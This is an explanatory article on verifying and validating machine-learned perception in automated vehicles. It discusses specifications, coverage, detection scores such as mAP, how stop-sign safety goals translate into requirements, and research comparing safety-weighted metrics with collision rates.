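# Verifying and Validating Machine-Learning Perception with Data and Simulation

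## Why does testing machine-learned perception depend so heavily on data?

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle, train or aircraft that uses sensor signals to determine which objects are around it, where they are and how they move. The signals come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Most current systems use machine learning to recognize objects. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the network (its weights) until its output agrees closely with the marks. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it will recognize a cyclist in fog. To find out, engineers run the network on recorded or simulated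 data and count its mistakes.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

A car's front camera captures a frame in a town at dusk, with four pedestrians in view. The software receives the frame as a grid of about two million pixels, each with three numbers for its color. A neural network called a detector takes in the grid and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position and size in the image, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Other software drops the low-confidence boxes, matches the rest to boxes from earlier frames, and estimates each object's distance and speed. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, receives only the resulting list of objects. In this example, the list includes a pedestrian 22 meters ahead, walking toward the road at 1.4 meters per second. The planner sends a braking command, and control software sets the brake pressure.

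In this arrangement the planner has no image to check the list against. If the list omits a pedestrian, the car drives on. If a shadow is listed as a pedestrian, the car may brake hard unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) uses the same division into perception, planning and control, and notes that control can do without machine learning. Some developers have instead trained a single network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) advised that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, should not encourage this. Such a network has no separate detector to test, and retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure arbitrarily.

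Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether a system that meets them is fit for its real use. Suppose a detector is required to find pedestrians at up to 50 meters, and it does. It passes verification, but if cars on the intended road need 80 meters to stop, it fails validation because the required range was too short.

In machine learning, "validation" has an unrelated meaning. A "validation set" is a batch of labeled examples on which developers compare candidate models. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes validation in this sense as a way to judge how well a model generalizes and to select its hyper-parameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the shape of the network. A high score on a validation set is weak evidence that a model is fit for the road, because the developers chose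 the model partly for that score.

### Why "detect pedestrians" is not a full specification

Verifying software means checking it against a requirement. For much conventional software, engineers can write requirements that let a tester work out the right output for any input. For example, a warning lamp must switch on if the wheel-speed signal disappears for more than 100 milliseconds.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries to define "pedestrian". The Merriam-Webster dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary then leads from "person" to "human", and each further definition relies on another undefined word. The white paper concedes that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It does the most harm when the concept in the requirement (a human)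 is very different from the data the software receives (a grid of pixels), which is also where machine learning works best.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) states that a specification for pedestrian detection may cover pose, movement and activity, and should also cover anything else that affects detection, such as lighting, clothing, how much of the person is hidden and how crowded the street is. It should also give a detection range for each kind of situation, with limits on uncertainty and delay. Such a specification makes the task much clearer, but it still does not define which arrangements of pixels represent a person.

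Some requirements for perception can be written as rules. For example, Salay and colleagues note that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so software can reject any taller detection. Another rule, from *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, is that adding snow to a picture should not change its classification. Testers can check such rules without defining a pedestrian, but a detector could satisfy all of them and still miss people. Salay and colleagues suggest that this kind of perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", citing evidence that people grasp everyday categories partly through rules and partly through examples. If so, the lack of a complete specification is also the reason for using machine learning.

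*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a numerical requirement, which is to identify any person present in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A tester can apply this requirement only to images in which someone has already marked the people, so the marks, rather than the requirement, define what counts as a person.

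For this reason the white paper treats the training dataset as part of the system's specification and applies the usual criteria for specifications to it, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. Kuwajima and colleagues, from the car-parts maker DENSO and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, propose that developers treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. In their small example, 40% of the test data shows fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition has its own targets. By day the model must classify 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles correctly, because pedestrians are common then. At night it must reach 85% for both.

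A set of examples is an odd specification, though, because it is always incomplete and leaves the software's behavior between examples undefined. Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes fully specified behavior, so that engineers can trace each part of the software back to a hazard it controls. As a partial remedy, they propose writing requirements for the data, checking the data against them, and using coverage of the relevant conditions as a stand-in for completeness.

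### Why inspecting the code reveals little

In conventional software, the code itself is a second source of evidence. Reviewers read it line by line, and testers measure code coverage, the share of the program that their tests execute. If no test runs the branch for "obstacle closer than ten meters", testers can see the gap in the coverage figure.

The code that runs a trained network is mostly a series of multiplications and additions, the same for every image. The weights distinguish a good detector from a useless one, and code coverage does not measure them. *DeepXplore* (2017) ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of fifteen networks, three of them for driving, and code coverage reached 100% every time. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, one input is enough to reach full coverage.

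Researchers looked for a substitute inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, its basic computing units, that at least one test input activates. In the *DeepXplore* experiment, it was between 2.5% and 3.9% for the driving networks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that a few inputs usually produce high neuron coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the *DeepXplore* figures. It also cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage measures of this kind and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets. A correlation did appear for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to provoke errors. For ordinary road images, then, high neuron coverage is poor evidence that the tests would have exposed the detector's faults.

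Machine-learned software is also hard to verify by reading its code. Salay and colleagues assessed which of the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units apply to machine learning. Techniques that don't look inside the software, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, apply unchanged. A walk-through, in which colleagues step through the code together, cannot be used directly on a neural network. A ban on using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in machine learning.

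When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* interprets ISO 26262 as treating every such failure as serious. A trained detector, however, almost always fails on some of its test images, and there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can add similar images to the training data and train again, but the new model may differ from the old one in unexpected ways. In aviation, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier report on certifying neural networks, according to which the link from requirements to implementation "is statistical rather than deterministic". A detector with fixed weights normally returns the same boxes for the same frame, but it is uncertain how far its results on tested frames carry over to untested ones.

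The mathematics of that step is short. Let X be an input, Y the correct answer and f(X) the model's answer, and let L be a loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error that matters is the average over everything the system will meet:

R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the full distribution of inputs and answers. A tester can compute the average over n test examples:

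R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

A model that gives 30 wrong answers on 1,000 test examples has a measured error rate of 0.03. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* states that this rate approximates the error rate in operation well only if the examples are independent random draws from the distribution that the system will face. The reliability of the test result therefore depends on how the test data are chosen.

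### Operating conditions and three sets of data

That condition is meaningless until someone specifies the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which the system is meant to operate. An ODD might be motorways by day, in dry weather or rain, at up to 130 km/h. Within an ODD, engineers describe scenarios, which are sequences of traffic events that they can record, replay or simulate. For example, a child might step out between parked cars 20 meters ahead of a car moving at 40 km/h.

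Hawkins and colleagues require three separate datasets. Development data includes the training examples and what machine-learning practitioners call the "validation set". Developers use internal test data to evaluate each candidate model as many times as they like. Verification data stays hidden from them until they consider a model ready for release, because once they know of an image on which the model fails, they can always find a model that gets that image right, but that model may do no better on similar images.

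Under this guidance, the people who gather verification data should try to break the model with realistic but difficult cases, such as a car using high beam in fog and rain on an icy road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Kuwajima and colleagues instead want test data to mirror the conditions of use. They criticize the common practice of splitting one collection into training and test parts, because the parts resemble each other while their relation to real operation stays unknown. Both aims are sound, but they need separate measurements. Hard cases expose faults, but a test set full of them overstates how often the system will fail on the road. A set in everyday proportions can be used to estimate that failure rate, but it may contain very few hard cases. Testers who combine the two sets need to record which one each image came from.

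### The basic scores

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with reference labels, the answers they treat as correct (often called ground truth). In the frame at dusk, people have drawn a box around each of the four pedestrians. Suppose the detector returns five pedestrian boxes, which the table lists in order of confidence.

| Box | Confidence | Overlap with a labeled pedestrian | Counts as | Recall so far | Precision so far |
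|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | found | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | found | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 (a mailbox) | false detection | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | found | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 (a shadow) | false detection | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here three of four, or 0.75. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, here three of five, or 0.60. Raising one tends to lower the other. If a developer discards every box with a confidence below 0.80, only boxes 1 and 2 remain, so precision rises to 1.00 and recall drops to 0.50.

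The overlap column gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the reference box divided by the total area they cover. Box 4 is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, like its reference box, but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 40 × 100 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. In the table, a pedestrian counts as found if the overlap is at least 0.5. If the testers require 0.75 instead, box 4 becomes a false detection and its pedestrian a missed one, so the same detector's recall falls to 0.50 and its precision to 0.40.

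Average precision condenses the table into one number. For each labeled pedestrian, testers take the precision at the point in the list where the detector found that person, or zero if it never did, and average the results: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, and some benchmarks also average over several overlap thresholds. If the same detector reaches 0.91 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80, even though it missed one pedestrian in four. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) warns that, under certain assumptions about the planner, overlap has no direct correlation with safety.

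### What practitioners reported

The car industry met these problems as soon as it took up deep neural networks, which have many layers. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed 64 papers, held six workshops with Swedish industry partners and surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017. Many of the papers were about aircraft, and most of the 29 published between 2002 and 2007 dealt with neural networks in adaptive flight controllers. The workshops used a camera that detects animals as their running example. They left basic questions open, including whether a misclassification could count as a kind of hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets target rates, and what sufficient test coverage would mean for a network. In the survey, 29 of the 49 practitioners said their organizations found it particularly challenging to verify and validate features based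 on machine learning, and 10 thought their organizations were well prepared. The literature favored formal proofs, control theory and probabilistic methods, while practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of them rated extremely promising.

A later interview study gives a closer view of daily work. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports its first results, and a longer article, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues), adds what the interviewees said about quality, verification and validation. The researchers held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The practitioners included product owners, system architects, test and machine-learning engineers, a safety engineer and people who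 work on labeling data. Several researchers coded each transcript by theme and later presented the findings at a workshop of about 20 people, many of them interviewees.

The researchers recruited a small sample through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. Group interviews also encourage agreement, and the researchers note that opinions within the groups were rather harmonized. Some findings come from a single speaker. The interviews are more than four and a half years old, so comments about what simulators can do describe the tools of that time. These limits make the study poor evidence of how common each problem is today, though it is still good evidence of which problems practitioners ran into.

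The groups differed on requirements. One interviewee described a traditional breakdown that starts from a goal, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and assigns parts of it to ever smaller components. Another thought it "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements", and that team began with a rough set and refined it through testing. It was often feasible to link a vehicle function to a rough accuracy for perception, but much harder to work out from that how precisely people must label the training images.

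Verification and validation came up in six of the seven interviews, and Habibullah and colleagues conclude that machine learning has made both more data-intensive. Much of the extra work is in choosing the data. Recording every possible condition is impractical, so the interviewees wanted an efficient way to sample at least the most common operating conditions. One described sorting camera images by the conditions in the ODD to see what was missing, and selecting more images from night or snow if the model did badly there. Images of animals were hard to get because someone first has to find the few frames that contain them. Another interviewee asked how anyone would measure coverage of child pedestrians: "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" Sampling the common conditions does not show whether that variety is covered, and the interviewees warned that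 a study of data distributions can miss rare cases that are critical for safety.

The interviewees tracked a set of statistical measures over a catalog of scenarios instead of comparing each result with one correct value, as a conventional test does. In one account, engineers "run millions of the scenarios and get the statistical analysis report". Even a single maneuver may have a range of correct outcomes. For example, a parking maneuver passes if the car stops within a set distance of the vehicle behind it and of the wall. These statistics don't set a pass mark, however. One participant wondered whether recognizing 99% of the boxes was enough, and how to trade precision against recall. Another complained that ISO 26262 provides no such numbers and requires a product to always be correct.

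Interviewees were both most hopeful and most doubtful about simulation. Some scenarios are too dangerous to stage with a human driver, and one interviewee believed that companies such as Waymo and Uber ran 99.95% of their test cases virtually. Others asked how simulator results could support claims about driving on real roads, and one doubted that synthetic camera or lidar data was good enough yet for validation. The most concrete suggestion was to run comparable tests in the simulator and in a real vehicle, compare the measurements, and trust the simulator where they agree. That works for ordinary driving, but engineers most want a simulator for rare and dangerous events, and they have the fewest real recordings of those to compare it with.

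## How does a safety goal become a score, and does the score track safety?

Safety goals for a car concern events on the road, such as driving past a stop sign, while a detector's test results are numbers such as recall and mAP. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how engineers get from the goals to the numbers, using the example of a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images. Hawkins, lead author of the AMLAS guidance, wrote it for BSI, the British standards body, to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles.

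### From missed signs to three requirements

Following ISO 26262, the engineers first work out how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles of driving. They then estimate how many signs it will meet over that distance and convert the limit into a maximum probability of missing each sign. Hawkins doesn't specify either number. If the limit were one miss and the car met 200 signs, the maximum probability would be 0.5%.

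The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, and the detector returns a separate result for every frame. Decision software collects the results and judges when there is enough evidence to stop. The system architect specifies how many frames with a detection this software needs for each sign. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road determine how far away it must start to react. From these factors Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements for the detector, without showing the arithmetic:

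- It must correctly detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 meters.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 meters of their true position.

A false detection may cause a rear-end collision or lead other drivers to overtake suddenly. A sign's position also matters on complex roads. For example, if the detector misplaces a sign that applies only to traffic leaving a motorway, cars staying on the motorway may brake abruptly.

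The second requirement is ambiguous. It most likely means that in more than 99% of the frames without a stop sign, the detector must report none. It could also mean that the detector must not report a nonexistent sign with confidence above 99%, which would allow it to report one in every frame at 98% confidence. Testers would have to settle which meaning is intended before writing a test.

### What "95% of frames" means for one sign

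At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 meters per second, so it needs 5.8 seconds for the last 80 meters before a sign. At 10 frames a second, the camera captures the sign in about 58 frames. A detector that only just meets the first requirement misses the sign in 5% of frames. If these misses were independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of missing a sign in all 58 frames would be

0.05⁵⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶

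No fleet would ever experience it. But the causes of a miss tend to persist. A branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably still hide it a tenth of a second later, and a faded sign stays faded. Let R be the detector's recall for one particular sign, which varies from sign to sign. The requirement fixes only the average of R, at 0.95. If misses are independent among the frames of a single sign, the probability of missing a sign throughout is

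P = E[(1 − R)⁵⁸]

P is smallest when R is 0.95 for every sign, which gives the tiny number above. P is largest, at 0.05, when the detector finds 95% of the signs in every frame and never finds the other 5%. With 200 signs per 1,000 miles, a detector with this test result could therefore miss almost none of them or as many as ten, while the assumed limit is one.

A detection can also come too late. A car that reacts within one second and brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs 62 meters to stop from 50 km/h. To allow such a stop, the detector must find the sign while the car is between 80 and 62 meters away. That covers about the first 13 of the 58 frames, where the sign appears smallest. If all the misses fell in those frames, the detector could fail to find 22% of the signs in time for a comfortable stop and still average 95%. Harder braking would still stop the car in time in many of these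 cases, but Hawkins chose the detection distance to avoid excessive braking.

Detectors do sometimes miss the same object for many frames in a row. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on two public datasets of recorded traffic, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In one recording, a detector that combines camera and lidar missed a car in the recording vehicle's lane for 160 frames, or about 16 seconds. In another, it missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds, since nuScenes labels only two frames a second. The researchers counted an object as missed if no predicted box had its center within 2 meters of the object's center, so the detector may have detected these cars but put them in the wrong place. They picked both cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show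 how common such runs are.

Slow traffic also distorts frame counts. A car that queues for ten seconds within sight of a stop sign adds 100 nearly identical frames to the test, more than a whole approach to another sign adds.

Testers can avoid these problems by counting encounters. An encounter is one approach to one sign, and it counts once however many frames show the sign. The requirement might then be that, for at least 99.5% of signs, the detector delivers as many detections as the decision software needs before the car is 62 meters from the sign.

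The limit on false detections has the same gap. At 10 frames a second, 1% of frames is 360 an hour. If these errors are isolated, the decision software can discard them. But the 360 frames could also come from six advertising boards, each of which the detector mistakes for a stop sign throughout a six-second approach.

### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next replaces the three requirements with one that developers can use to build and select models: the mAP for detecting a stop sign must be at least 0.90. A further requirement extends this to listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because mAP combines missed objects, false detections and the fit of the boxes, Hawkins treats it as a weighted assessment of all three safety requirements. The example also says that someone must justify the threshold by showing that a detector with this mAP satisfies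 those requirements.

That is hard to show because a detector can score 0.90 and still break any one of the three. For example, a test set might have 1,000 frames with one stop sign in each, and a sign might count as found if the predicted and labeled boxes overlap by at least 0.5.

| Detector | Result on 1,000 frames | Average precision | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | finds 900 signs, no false detections | 0.90 | detection in 95% of frames |
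| B | finds 960 signs, reports a nonexistent sign in 20 frames | about 0.94 | false detections in fewer than 1% of frames |
| C | finds all 1,000 signs, but every box is slightly too small (overlap 0.80) | 1.00 | position within 1.2 meters |

The table's results for detector B are based on the assumptions that false boxes are spread evenly over the range of confidence and that frames without a sign produce them at the same rate as frames with one. Detector C fails because a given overlap does not correspond to a fixed error in distance. A centered box with 80% of the true area has 89% of the true width. If the car estimates distance from the size of the sign in the image, the sign seems 12% farther away than it is. The error is just under 1.2 meters for a sign 10 meters away and 9.4 meters for one 80 meters away.

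Hawkins notes that overlap is not a distance in meters. The example asks engineers to calculate distances from the video images and use them to show that an overlap too poor for the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. A safety argument needs the reverse, that every box more than 1.2 meters out of place also has an overlap too poor for the mAP requirement, but Detector C is a counterexample.

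The threshold of 0.90 is also incomplete without a rule for calculating the score. For the frame at dusk, the detector's average precision was 0.69 when a box needed an overlap of 0.5 to count as correct, but the same five boxes give 0.50 when the required overlap is 0.75. The score can be even more misleading if the mean covers other classes. If testers averaged over all 43 kinds of traffic sign in the example's dataset, a detector that scored 0.92 on the other 42 and 0.06 on stop signs would still reach 0.90. The wording "in detecting a stop sign" seems to rule out averaging over other classes, but that leaves only one class to take a mean over.

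In the example, the developers choose the final model from the candidates that pass, selecting the one with the best trade-off between missed and false signs, given how each error affects the vehicle. They need the two error rates separately to do this, so they do not rely on mAP alone.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, treats the two errors separately from the start. A missed pedestrian is a hazard of very high severity. "Ghost braking", in which the car brakes when no pedestrian is there, has high severity. It can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The developers of the stop-sign detector could also treat errors separately by using mAP to compare models and then testing the chosen model against each of the three safety requirements.

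### Scores tied to the driving task

Separate counts of missed and false objects still treat all objects alike. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 meters away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 meters ahead on a collision course.

One early remedy was to measure how much detection errors change the car's plan. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) ran a planner twice on each scene, once with the labeled objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, the planner returned probabilities for where the car would go next, and the score was the divergence between the two distributions. Missing a car far behind barely changes the plan, so it has little effect on the score. When people without special training compared errors, they agreed with this score significantly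 more often than with standard detection scores.

The weakness of this approach is that the score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a similar measure, acknowledges that the same detections may score differently with another planner. Its scores can be compared only when they use the same planner, which developers must verify first. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) adds that a planner trained on perfect boxes may not react like one that engineers have tuned to a real detector. To understand a bad score, developers would also have to study how the planner fails. The paper instead measures the error in the gap between the car and the object, which needs no planner and is easy to interpret.

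Distance can also serve as a weight. Give each object i a weight wᵢ equal to one divided by its distance, and calculate

weighted recall = (sum of wᵢ over the objects found) / (sum of wᵢ over all objects)

Suppose four pedestrians stand 22, 40, 60 and 80 meters away, and the detector misses one. Its ordinary recall is 0.75 whichever one it misses. Its distance-weighted recall is 0.87 if it misses the farthest and 0.54 if it misses the nearest. But distance is a crude guide to danger, because a pedestrian 10 meters away behind a fence gets more weight than a truck 40 meters away on a collision course.

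Other measures therefore include motion and injury. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers for each object. The first, criticality, comes partly from the time T in seconds until a collision:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(T − 2.5)))

C is 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four seconds. The second quantity is the likely severity of a collision. For pedestrians, it comes from a statistical model of real accidents that uses the car's speed and the person's age. The total weights the worst error sixteen times and the next worst four times as heavily as each of the others, so that many easy detections cannot offset a dangerous miss. That aim is sensible, but other weights would be just as defensible and would give a different score.

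*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a score that penalizes missed objects in zones where a collision is possible and includes the time the system takes to detect an object. On KITTI, a public driving dataset, the tested system had an mAP of 0.37 and a safety score of 0.47. On simulated rural scenes, its mAP was lower, at 0.22, but its safety score was higher, at 0.58. Gamerdinger and colleagues left detection time out of their own score because it correlates heavily with whether a collision occurs. Detection time is still worth reporting separately, because at 50 km/h each second before the first detection uses up 14 of the 80 meters in the stop-sign requirement.

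Kaul and colleagues express errors as braking. Suppose the car travels at speed v and the detector reports a phantom object at distance R, moving in the same direction at speed u. With a reaction time t, the car would have to brake at

a = (v − u)² / (2(R − (v − u)t))

A car traveling at 8 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds could stop for a stationary phantom, or falsely detected object, 25 meters ahead by braking gently at 1.4 m/s². The researchers multiply the average braking required over the phantom's lifetime by its duration to get the total unnecessary speed reduction. One phantom that lasted 19 seconds never required more than 1.6 m/s², but its total was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. For a missed object, they record the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss.

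These measures can reverse a comparison. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced more false cars than the rival pipeline AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but CenterPoint's false cars accounted for about a third less unnecessary braking in total. On Argoverse 2, the order was reversed.

Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. The share above the thresholds still overstates the danger, because the calculation does not account for lanes. On nuScenes, roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the ego vehicle's path. The researchers recommend the method for finding errors worth a closer look, but say it cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

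### How well do scores predict collisions?

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) observed that none of the earlier proposals they reviewed included numbers showing that the new score tracked driving performance more closely than mAP. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors to test. They connected each detector to the same planner and drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometers through dense traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. Then they calculated how closely each detection score correlated with the number of collisions.

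Liao, Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison for their own score in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022). They require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car, and to be no farther away than the object. The score multiplies the share of the object's outline that the box covers by the ratio of true to predicted distance, with the ratio capped at 1. For a truck 10 meters away, a box that covers 90% of the outline but sits at 11 meters scores 0.9 × 10/11 = 0.82. A detector that placed every object directly in front of the car would get a perfect score but leave the car unable to move. The researchers therefore average their score with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed.

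The study tested 12 camera detectors in a simulated car park. A pedestrian crossed the driveway, and the car braked fully if the detector reported any object within braking range. The car made 100 runs with each detector.

| Detection score | Correlation with number of collisions, 16 detectors (Schreier and colleagues) | Correlation with collision rate, 12 detectors (Liao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
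| mAP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| mAP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | – |
| Difference between planned paths, average | 0.770 | – |
| Difference between planned paths, end point | 0.653 | – |
| Coverage-and-distance score, averaged with nuScenes score | – | 0.925 |

The figures are absolute values; better scores went with fewer collisions. In both studies, standard scores did well, and scores that gave more weight to nearby or dangerous errors did somewhat better. Planner-based scores did worst, possibly because they average over every frame of a route, so a short dangerous error has little effect among hours of harmless frames.

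However, the samples are small. With 12 independent detectors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.21 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.699 and 0.75 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.925. But the detectors were not independent, because ten of them were retrained versions of a single model. The test also favored the new score, which does not penalize a detector for placing people closer to the car than they are, an error that makes this car brake early.

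The CARLA study included half-trained detectors, which widened the range of quality, so a score that separated poor detectors from good ones may not help much in choosing between two good ones. The researchers also calculated the detection scores from recordings of the same drives in which they counted collisions, whereas a developer would normally use a separate dataset. They used only one planner and warn that others might respond to different errors. Inverse-distance weighting predicted collisions better but overall driving performance worse, since it favors defensive cars that complete less of their routes.

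In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that some of nine detectors with strong standard scores did less well on the coverage-and-distance score. They also found that, with lidar alone, adding roadside sensors to those on the car raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. When they used a version of overlap that gives more weight to the side of an object nearest the car, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 0.7. The combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away, which ordinary overlap does not distinguish from placing them too near.

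In a third experiment, the researchers added the weighted overlap to the training objective of SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and planning together. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell nearly 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. The nuScenes detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so choosing by that score would have favored the version with more collisions. These collisions are hypothetical, because the researchers checked planned paths against recorded traffic, which could not react to the car.

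The same article then converts detection scores into accidents, but the evidence for this step is much too thin. It assumes 5.48 collisions a year at an intersection and estimates that roadside sensors would cut them to 2.67. The calculation uses a correlation of −0.8, guided by the car-park experiment, and takes the spread in collisions to be √5.48, or about 2.3 a year. That spread measures random variation from year to year, not how much a better detector helps. The researchers call their assumptions strong and present the result as an initial estimate.

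It also matters which collisions the testers count. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), the simulated car steers along a fixed route without information about other road users, so the detector affects only the braking. The researchers drove 155 routes three times each and counted missed occasions for braking, needless hard braking and preventable collisions. They excluded side and rear impacts, and collisions in which the need to brake arose too late (at 50 km/h, less than 2.7 seconds before contact). Braking could not have prevented most collisions on these routes, so a raw count would have included mostly collisions that no detector could have changed. The paper states that its experiment characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety.

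### Small errors that cause crashes

A correlation describes detectors on average, so a single run of errors can still make a planner fail while the score stays high. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such runs with two planners in five simulated scenarios, including overtaking, turning at a junction and following another car. Before searching, they tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario.

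The search began by deleting each of the other vehicles in turn from the planner's input, to find those whose absence caused a crash. For each of these vehicles, a program found the shortest absence that still caused the crash. It then put the vehicle back in some of the frames, with small errors in position and direction, and kept a change only if the detection score rose and the crash still happened.

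For a left turn, the program caused a crash with one missed detection among 390 and an average position error of 6 centimeters, which gave a nuScenes detection score of 0.98 out of 1. For overtaking, two misses and an average error of 21 centimeters were enough, with a score of 0.94. Most of the crashes had scores above the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on real recordings. The errors were dangerous because they were concentrated around the times when the two cars came close. Some also shifted step by step from frame to frame, which caused errors in the object-tracking software. Following a car in the same lane was more robust. The highest-scoring crash in that scenario scored only 0.81, with 148 missed detections among 475. Another had only 63 misses but larger position errors, averaging 55 centimeters, and scored 0.78.

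The researchers could not say how often such errors would occur on the road, so the experiment gives no crash rate. The errors were fairly likely under their statistical model of the detector, but random changes to them soon prevented the crash, so each dangerous combination occupies only a small region of the possible combinations. The experiment does show that meeting a pass mark on these scores, even a near-perfect one, cannot by itself rule out a crash.

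### When standard scores are still the better choice

Standard scores have practical advantages over newer ones. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate their detection scores, but three days to put one detector through the driving test. A developer with hundreds of candidate models has time only for the detection scores.

Recall and mAP also work without a planner. Liao and colleagues noted in 2022 that, in mass production, separate companies often develop the detector and the software that uses it. A detector supplier can report recall and mAP before anyone has chosen a planner, and the figures stay valid when the planner changes. A car maker can compare two suppliers on the same data, which would be difficult if each supplier used its own danger weights.

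Even mAP scores are not always comparable, because published surveys list more than ten variants of the calculation. Some benchmarks measure precision at 11 fixed recall levels, others at 40 or at every level that occurs. The dusk frame scores 0.69 by the method used earlier and 0.68 with 11 levels. Such small differences matter little in research, but they can decide whether a detector meets a required score of 0.90. A requirement therefore has to name the variant, the overlap threshold and the dataset.

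The evidence supports using standard scores to discard weak models early, but not to accept a detector, because a detector with a high score can still have a cluster of misses or a few badly timed errors. Accepting the stop-sign detector would depend on how many signs it found in time, with separate limits for false stops and for position errors in meters, followed by tests with the actual planner.

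## How do recordings become test results, and who decides the right answer?

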